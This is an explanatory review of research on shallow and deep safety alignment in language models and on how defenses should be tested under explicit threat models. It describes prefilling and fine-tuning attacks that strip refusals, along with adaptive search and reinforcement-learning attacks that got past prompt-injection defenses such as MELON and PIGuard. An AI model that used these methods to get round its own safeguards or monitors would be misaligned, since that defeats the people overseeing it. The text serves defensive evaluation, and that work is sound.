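# Attacker Assumptions and Threat-Model Reporting in Research on Deep Safety Alignment

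## Deep safety alignment and the parts of a threat model

Deep safety alignment is safety training that affects more than the first few words of a language model's answer, so that the model can return to refusing even after a harmful start. Shallow safety alignment mainly changes how answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced both terms in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argued that shallow alignment helps explain why several quite different attacks succeed. Other researchers have since proposed ways to deepen alignment and usually report that the improved model holds up under attack. The value of such a report depends on what the attacker in the test could do, which security researchers describe in a threat model.

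### How models answer and refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the request and the answer so far, and a token sampled from those probabilities is added to the answer. This procedure doesn't check where the earlier tokens came from, so if someone else supplied the first ten, the model continues from those ten.

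A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and often complies with harmful requests. In safety training, developers train it further on example refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests. The resulting refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model with about seven billion parameters, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues gave it.

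In a prefilling attack, the attacker fixes the first tokens of the answer and the model, which generates text token by token, continues from there. Anyone running a model on their own machine can do this, and some companies have offered it through their APIs. Fine-tuning is further training on a small new dataset, which changes the model's parameters, or weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API for less than $0.20, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

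An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filters. Someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, so any refusal has to come from the model itself. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefilled answer opening on 50 open-weight models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from all 50.

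### The evidence that alignment is shallow

In their 2024 paper Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, position by position. They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer from a GPT-3.5 Turbo model whose safeguards they had removed, and computed at each position $k$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

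where $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $\pi$ stands for the probabilities that each model gives to the next token. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. A little way into a harmful answer, then, the safety-trained model predicts nearly what the base model predicts.

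A second experiment measured the effect of a refusal opening by itself. Without one, the base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers prefilled a refusal opening, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which of five openings they used. For the base Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Neither base model had received safety training. Both had learned from ordinary text that a response that opens as a refusal tends to continue as one, so training that only makes the opening likely will look successful.

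The arithmetic is simple. Write a harmful answer $h$ as its first token $h_1$ and the rest, $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Safety training can make a model never start a harmful answer, yet leave it certain to continue one that has been started for it. A test that only sends harmful requests will miss this weakness, but an attacker can exploit it by prefilling the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues prefilled a growing number of harmful tokens, the safety-trained models went from almost no harmful answers to more than 50%. Fine-tuning exploited the same weakness. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the earliest tokens changed the most.

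Safety training can stop at the opening of an answer because people who write example answers do not normally write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded on its own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, a bad continuation almost never comes up for correction. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from the training gradients. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the remaining tokens confidently, so training on them changes little. Their proof assumes that these probabilities approach 1, but the ones they measured in two Llama models are closer to 0.5. The derivation therefore offers a plausible mechanism but does not prove that real systems behave this way.

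The 2024 experiments covered two small model families, but the pattern has persisted in newer models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% on recent models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) still called genuinely deep alignment an open challenge, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) described the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

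Researchers have pursued three kinds of remedy. Prefix recovery trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, which greatly reduced the success of prefilling in the first tests. Constrained fine-tuning adds a penalty during further training that keeps the probabilities of the first output tokens close to the aligned model's. Representation-level methods change or read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use a simple classifier that reads activations partway through an answer and stops it if they indicate harm.

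Papers on such remedies often present a new measurement of depth as evidence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, on a logarithmic scale, and finds that average suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, diverges strongly from the base model throughout its answers. These measurements are useful, but they come from running a model over a fixed set of texts, with nobody trying to get around the defense. To find out whether a more deeply aligned model is harder to attack, a researcher has to specify an attacker.

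### Goal, access, knowledge and budget

A threat model states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget under which a defense is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs, treats the threat model as part of the defense. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since some sufficiently powerful attacker always wins. It divides a threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. For language models, dividing capabilities further into access and budget is helpful.

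The goal is what the attacker counts as success, such as one usable answer to one request or a model that no longer refuses anything. Access is what the attacker can observe or change: prompts, the start of the answer, output probabilities, activations or weights. These kinds of access have no simple order from weakest to strongest. For example, a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the vendor's interface changes the weights without seeing them, and the vendor still controls the training algorithm. Budget covers the queries, samples, optimization steps, training examples and money the attacker may use.

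Knowledge means knowing how the defense works and using that in the attack. It is easy to confuse with access, partly because the standard terms combine the two. Carlini and colleagues classify "white-box" (the attacker has the model and its parameters) and "black-box" (the attacker does not) as knowledge. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) likewise grades the attacker's knowledge, from none to complete, over five components of the attacked system, including the trained classifier.

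*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a defense that trains an image classifier to flag manipulated images. The defense caught 98.5% of them when the attacker did not know about it and none when the attacker did. But the attacker who knew about the defense also had the defended model's parameters, so the comparison cannot show how much knowledge and access each contributed to the failure.

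With language models, an attacker's access often doesn't match their knowledge of the target. A person can download an open-weight model and run a published attack on it without knowing how its developer trained the refusals, while someone who has read the defense paper may have only a chat window. Struppek and colleagues tested Qwen3-Next Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Their best general-purpose opening for the model's answer succeeded on about 32% of requests, and an opening tailored to how that model behaves succeeded on 54.8%. The attacker had the same control over the start of the answer in both tests, and only the understanding of the target had improved.

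Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the defense, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know it.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the result of a test as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge may be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, and any of these can be wrong. Qi and colleagues call the same share the "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack. For both rates, they count only answers that their judge, GPT-4, gives the top score on a five-point scale.

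Three collections of test requests appear again and again:

- HEx-PHI, from the 2023 fine-tuning paper, has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.
- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions.
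- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviors, of which 400 use text alone and 110 also use an image.

Even for a fixed set of requests, ASR depends on how it is measured. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's answers can shift ASR by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier papers. The way successes are counted matters at least as much. Struppek and colleagues report one ASR for the single most effective type of opening and another that counts an attack on a request as successful if any of the 23 types works. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the first figure is the 32% above and the second is 75%.

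Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability of success, and that the threat model determines which probability that is. Two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR estimates its own accurately. The paper likens the usual practice to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Its analysis covers only attacks through prompts, but the objection applies at least as strongly to attacks that need the weights.

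### One defense, four attackers

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model to resume refusing after harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, publishes the weights and runs a chat site. A tester sends 300 harmful requests, gets 30 harmful answers and reports an ASR of 10%. Any of four attackers could have produced that figure.

| Attacker | Access | Knows the defense? | What the 10% supports |
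|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, who pastes in published jailbreak prompts | Chat window | No | Prompts written for other models mostly fail here. They may never have triggered the recovery training. |
| Reader, who has studied the defense paper and writes prompts against it | Chat window | Yes | Knowing the method helps little while the developer controls how answers start. |
| Downloader, who runs a published prefilling attack with short openings | Weights | No | The defense stops the kind of attack it trained on. Longer openings and fine-tuning remain untested. |
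| Specialist, who looks for whatever the training left uncovered | Weights | Yes | The defense withstood an attack aimed at it, for the effort spent. |

Only the specialist's 10% comes close to what people usually mean by "robust" for an open-weight model. The visitor's 10% may be good news for the chat site, but it is almost no evidence that the published weights are robust. The specialist can do everything the other three can, so with an equal budget, the specialist's best achievable ASR is at least as high as theirs. No such ordering holds between the reader and the downloader, because the reader has knowledge and the downloader has access.

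Measured attack success rates (ASRs) can violate even the ordering that does hold, because a knowledgeable attacker with a poorly designed attack may do worse than a less knowledgeable attacker who gets lucky. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious way of tailoring an attack to a defense often made the defense look much stronger than it was. A low ASR from a knowledgeable attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defense works unless the tester also reports what that attacker tried.

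Budget can change the figure for any of the four. Suppose a tester makes one attempt on each of 300 requests and measures an ASR of 10%. That result could come from a defense where every request has a 10% chance of success, or from one where 30 requests always succeed and the other 270 never do. With 20 independent attempts per request, the ASR would rise to about 88% for the first defense, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, and stay at 10% for the second.

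## The adaptive-attack standard in adversarial-examples research

The specialist in this example uses what security researchers call an adaptive attack, an attack designed around one particular defense. In machine learning, most of the rules for running and reporting such attacks come from work on image classifiers, where for several years researchers kept publishing defenses that others soon broke.

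An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The threat model typically caps the size of the alteration. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for instance, the attacker may change each of them by at most 0.031. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute its gradient, which shows how to adjust every pixel so that the classifier's error grows fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in that direction and brings the image back within the cap after each one. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a successful attack lowers this number.

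### What makes an attack adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker who knows the defense constructs after it is completely specified, restricted only by the threat model. If a developer changes the defense in response to an attack, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and a tester has to evaluate the new version afresh. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to a test set, which a developer should use only after the model is finished. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) adds that the attacker spends considerable resources, which makes budget part of the definition.

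A strong attack need not be adaptive. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that runs with fixed settings on any ordinary image classifier. They tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. However, AutoAttack is not tailored to each defense, and Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimal test.

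White-box access doesn't make an attack adaptive either, as the downloader in the four-attacker example showed, and an adaptive attacker may not need the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defense makes the gradient unusable, an attacker who understands this can estimate a usable one by querying the model.

An adaptive attack does not have to be new. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defenses using only existing techniques. But an attack designed to break one defense is not adaptive when a tester runs it unchanged on another. Tramèr and colleagues found such reuse common in papers that reported adaptive evaluations. They warn against it with an informal theorem: for any given attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defense that stops that attack.

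### What a defender may keep secret

The assumption that the attacker knows the defense goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published a study of military ciphers in 1883. He held that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Modern cryptographers therefore publish their algorithms and keep only the key secret.

Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and allow a defender a small secret of the same kind. The secret should generally be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system should not be able to extract any information about it. A defense that draws fresh random numbers for every input qualifies, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from. Adding one fixed random vector to the classifier's output fails the second condition, because an attacker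 can recover the vector by subtracting what the classifier should have produced from the output.

A secret can meet both conditions and still protect very little. One defense in the study by Athalye and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack covering many more of the possible random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step of their attack. This reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they never knew which choice it would make next.

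### How weak defenses came to look robust

A defense can stop PGD either by removing the adversarial examples or by leaving them in place but making them hard to find by following the gradient. Researchers call the second effect gradient masking, and developers have often produced it unintentionally.

A case that Croce and Hein worked through shows how easily this happens. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. PGD usually tries to increase the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image $x$ is

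$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to 0 and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand would produce this certainty without changing any label, because the largest score stays the largest. Croce and Hein found a published defense whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

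Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the parameters does better than one with access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger cap on the alteration does not raise the attack's success.
- An attack with no cap at all still fails on some images.

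If an attacker with more options does no better than one with fewer, or fails at something that must be possible, the attack is probably malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that claimed robustness against white-box attackers and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two, which both used adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples.

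Adversarial training can make a defense look stronger than it is when the developer tests with the same attack that supplied the training examples. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. PGD does not work directly on such strings, so the developers wrote a substitute attack, trained the classifier against it and then measured 80% robust accuracy against it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, but when they computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%. The classifier had learned to resist only a weak attack. Adversarial training without any encoding reached about 50%, so the encoding had reduced robustness. The developers' own results already contained a symptom of masking, since adversarial images generated on a different model had cut accuracy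 to 67%, below the 80% they measured with full access.

Some defenses looked robust only because the tester stopped the attack too early. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) trained a classifier to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. It reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for earlier adversarial training. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used the released evaluation code to show that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced it to 0.6%. The defense had slowed the search for adversarial examples without eliminating them. Its developers acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore refutes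 the claim for the public models but leaves the original figure unverified.

### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although by their account three of the thirteen papers contained no adaptive attack.

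Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen, shows how a developer can know the defense, have full access and still run a poor attack. The defense blends each incoming image with randomly chosen others, keeping 60% of the input in every blend, and averages the classifier's scores over 15 blends. The developers hoped blending would dilute the attacker's alteration. Without blending, the classifier, which already had a form of adversarial training, kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. With blending, the developers measured 63.4% against an attacker who ignored the defense and roughly 57% against their own adaptive attack.

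Tramèr and colleagues learned from the source code that this adaptive attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting altered images. Each run barely worked, so averaging the results did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues moved the defense's blending inside the attack, so that every PGD step followed a gradient averaged over the blends. After 50 steps, robust accuracy was 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the classifier without blending. Both attackers had the same access to the defense and knew the same facts about it, and they differed only in how well they used them.

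Another of the thirteen, ME-Net, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers tried two tailored attacks, and both did significantly worse than a general method from earlier work. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a general one, so they should have kept looking. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random deletions and reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%, which is lower than the more than 40% that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone.

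Tramèr and colleagues picked each of the thirteen defenses to illustrate a different idea, so their result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. They did report every defense they initially selected, and the developers of twelve confirmed the findings. Several defenses kept some robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. They argue that the original evaluations did not justify the reported robustness.

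### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues had already drawn up a long checklist, based on the early failures, for people who build or review defenses. Five of its items matter most for later work on language models. Other researchers have since written checklists specifically for language models.

A robustness claim should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities so that others can test it. Athalye and colleagues give the example of claiming 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031.

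An adaptive attack should target the whole defense. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested compresses each image before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial images for the classifier alone and showed that compression neutralized them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change up to 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together, and it succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier.

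One way to test whether an iterative attack has converged is to double its iterations. If the attack then finds more adversarial examples, it had not converged. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The same check works for an attacker who fine-tunes a language model, with training steps in place of PGD steps.

The Ensemble Diversity defense shows the value and limits of this test. Its developers ran PGD for 10 steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cut that to 26% with a better step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. More steps made no difference, so the attack now passed the doubling test. But three attempts per image, from different random starts, lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated on the images still classified correctly, lowered it to 0%. Passing the test means that more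 steps won't strengthen that attack, but it gives little indication of how well another attack would do.

Evaluations should plot attack success against budget, which in this literature usually means the size of the permitted alteration. The curve should rise until the attack succeeds on every image, because an attacker with no cap can replace the image with one from another class. The developers of a defense based on error-correcting codes drew such a curve and reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. They took the drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. But a change of that size can turn any image solid gray, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. Its failure to fall that far was evidence of masking. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the defense's accuracy from 57% to under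 5% at the much smaller cap of 0.031.

**Reporting the worst attack on each example.** Suppose a tester runs three attacks on four inputs. Attack A follows the gradient over many steps, attack B takes a single gradient step, and attack C uses only queries.

| Attack | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | 50% |
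| B | fails | succeeds | fails | fails | 25% |
| C | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | 25% |
| Worst case for each input | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails | 75% |

The average over the three attacks is 33%, and the best single attack reaches 50%. But an attacker who can run all three gets through on three inputs out of four. If $s_a(x)$ is 1 when attack $a$ succeeds on input $x$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ inputs

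$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_a s_a(x) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The checklist recommends reporting the left-hand side. Carlini and colleagues observe that the two sides are often close in practice for image classifiers. They can be far apart for language models, as the two figures for Qwen3-Next Thinking showed. The breakdown by input also helps diagnose gradient masking, which is a reasonable suspicion here because attack C succeeded on input 3 while attack A failed despite having more access.

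Randomized defenses make it harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that mislabeled 5% to 10% of unaltered images by chance. An attacker who resubmits the same image will eventually get an error, so a tester who counts any success over unlimited attempts will find that the defense always fails. In some tests on randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. A tester has to establish whether the threat model lets the attacker keep retrying before choosing between these rules.

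### The limits of the standard

Carlini and colleagues say that the items on their list are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. Some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the best-known form of adversarial training, did not. Carlini and colleagues ask readers not to follow the list mechanically and expected the common mistakes to change. Croce and Hein later confirmed part of this worry when they found that some researchers who tried to follow the guidelines still overestimated robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each defense.

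Researchers still use AutoAttack to meet the 2019 advice on evaluating defenses, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does in its experiments. AutoAttack covers the advice on diverse attacks and convergence but cannot supply an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with their own tailored attacks on four defenses. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two that the tailored attacks broke completely. The team concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

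That conclusion has held up less well than the rest of the paper. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses, and the best agent broke 18 of 24 exercise-style defenses but only 9 of 51 in their original research code. *Claudini* (2026) used coding agents to invent attack algorithms against language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum bar for evaluating a defense.

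Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must also stay within the defense paper's stated threat model. If the developers claim robustness to alterations up to a certain size, a larger alteration that fools the classifier does not break the defense, though it may show that the defense has little practical value. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning away a language model's refusals refutes a paper that promised safety for open weights without naming any limit on the attacker, but not one that claimed only resistance to prefilling.

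## Whether the adaptive-attack standard carries over to language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that the standard does apply to language models and that most defense research has stopped meeting it. Developers, they found, often replay a fixed set of prompts that worked against older models. Those who do run an attack algorithm tend to take a published one, give it a small budget and leave it unadapted to the defense. The argument against both habits runs as follows:

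1. Publishing or releasing a defense fixes it.
2. Attackers choose their strategy afterwards, when they can study the defense or probe it.
3. A test covers only the strategies that the tester tried, and attackers remain free to use any other.
4. A low ASR therefore supports a claim of robustness only if the tester made a serious attempt to break this particular defense and failed.

After releasing a model through a chat site, a company can still patch it or add a filter when a new attack appears. It can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so attackers can work on those for as long as they like.

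Nasr and colleagues argue that security evaluations cannot assume resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones, because attackers look for the cases where it doesn't. This makes fixed test sets more of a problem in security than elsewhere in machine learning, where accuracy often does carry over. Nasr and colleagues add that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

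A failed attack does not prove that a defense is robust, so an evaluation's value depends on how likely the attack was to find a weakness. Image researchers had projected gradient descent (PGD) and its successors, which search a small region around each image fairly reliably. Researchers who study language models have no comparably reliable attack.

### What changes when the target is a language model

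In *Position* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial machine learning for language models is not making progress. They say that even the simple image problems remain largely unsolved after a decade, and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Image researchers could limit how much an attacker changed an image because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, "dog" is the correct label and the attacker has not exposed an error. A language model should refuse to give bomb-making instructions however the request is phrased, so any text is a legitimate attack. Attackers can also change the language model itself. Fine-tuning it until it answers harmful requests is a real threat, whereas fine-tuning an image classifier until it mislabels everything would be a trivial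 way to win.

Without a cap, testers also lose a check from the 2019 checklist, which tells them to plot attack success against the size of the alteration and to expect the curve to reach 100%. A prompt has no comparable size. Testers can plot ASR against queries or training steps instead, but they can't say in advance where the curve should end, so a curve that levels off at 40% may reflect either a real defense or a poor attack.

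Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded also takes judgment, whereas an image attack succeeds when the label is wrong. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge struggle to say whether bomb-making instructions would work. A careless rule would count a model as failing when it only repeats harmful text the attacker supplied. Automatic raters are unreliable, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

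Automatic optimizers are weak on text because text changes in whole tokens. An attacker can shift a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't change a token by a small amount. The best-known gradient method for text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. In its original form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of optimization as close to random search.

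*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares attacks on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for instance to send messages or move money. In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The paper compares GCG, which needs the model's weights, with TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and revises them after seeing the target's replies. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG had an attack success rate of 24.1% and TAP 45.2%.

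The attacker with less access did better, which on an image classifier would be a symptom of gradient masking. Hofer and colleagues instead attribute the result to GCG's unstable optimization on a reasonable compute budget. The 2019 symptom is therefore a poor sign of gradient masking in language models, where it can appear without any defense. A failed GCG run is also weak evidence of robustness, even though GCG has full access to the weights.

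People come up with role-play, gradual persuasion and other tactics that are hard to express as an objective for an optimizer. Rando and colleagues concluded that the best attacks often came from human experts. Rando and colleagues also expect models designed to resist fine-tuning to be even harder to evaluate, because the tester has more settings to get wrong and must search over the weights, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

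They also consider the more hopeful view that preventing jailbreaks is easier than classifying images because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

### Twelve defenses, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to obtain a forbidden answer.

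They defined three levels of access: white-box, black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with only the final text. At every level, they assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They then chose, for each defense, the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families:

- **Gradient-based.** They used GCG against only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
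- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each request and is trained on the results. This attacker also received the methods section of the defense paper.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another model scores the results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
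- **Human.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The organizers did not tell them that a defense might be present.

Most of the defense papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the main automated result for eleven defenses, the last of which is MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The twelfth defense, circuit breakers, also failed.

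| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimized against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
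| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Search | About 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Check bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | Search | 95% |

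The contrast with the original figures is somewhat weaker in the detailed results. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses, but that 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defense gave little protection even against fixed attacks.

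The attack's success also depended on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search had an attack success rate of 75% with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this. They ran one search on each of 80 scenarios and note that results vary a lot between runs.

Other tests found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) got past eight prompt-injection defenses with ASRs above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B and found low ASRs under fixed attacks but ASRs of up to 50% under adaptive ones.

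This evidence is indirect for deep safety alignment. All of the attacks were text in the model's input, and none fixed the start of its answer or changed its weights. Only two of the twelve defenses were meant to protect refusals. The study shows that tests on known attacks can be badly misleading, but it does not show how well prefix recovery would hold up.

### What knowledge of the defense adds

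MELON gives the clearest measure of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. The defense assumes that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend on the user's request. At each step, it reruns the agent with that request replaced by a neutral task, such as summarizing the material the agent has read. If both runs attempt the same tool calls, the instruction behind them probably came from the material, so MELON stops the agent.

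Zhu and colleagues tested the defense with four fixed attack templates on 629 cases. The average attack success rate was 0.24% on GPT-4o and 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. They left out white-box attacks because most agents run on commercial models whose weights are private.

Nasr and colleagues ran their search against MELON twice on Llama-3.3-70B. It reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76% without explicit knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of the paper and implementation. With that knowledge, the search quickly settled on a tactic aimed at the difference between the two runs that MELON compares. Because the model and general method were the same in both searches, this comparison isolates the effect of knowledge far better than Carlini and Wagner's image experiment did.

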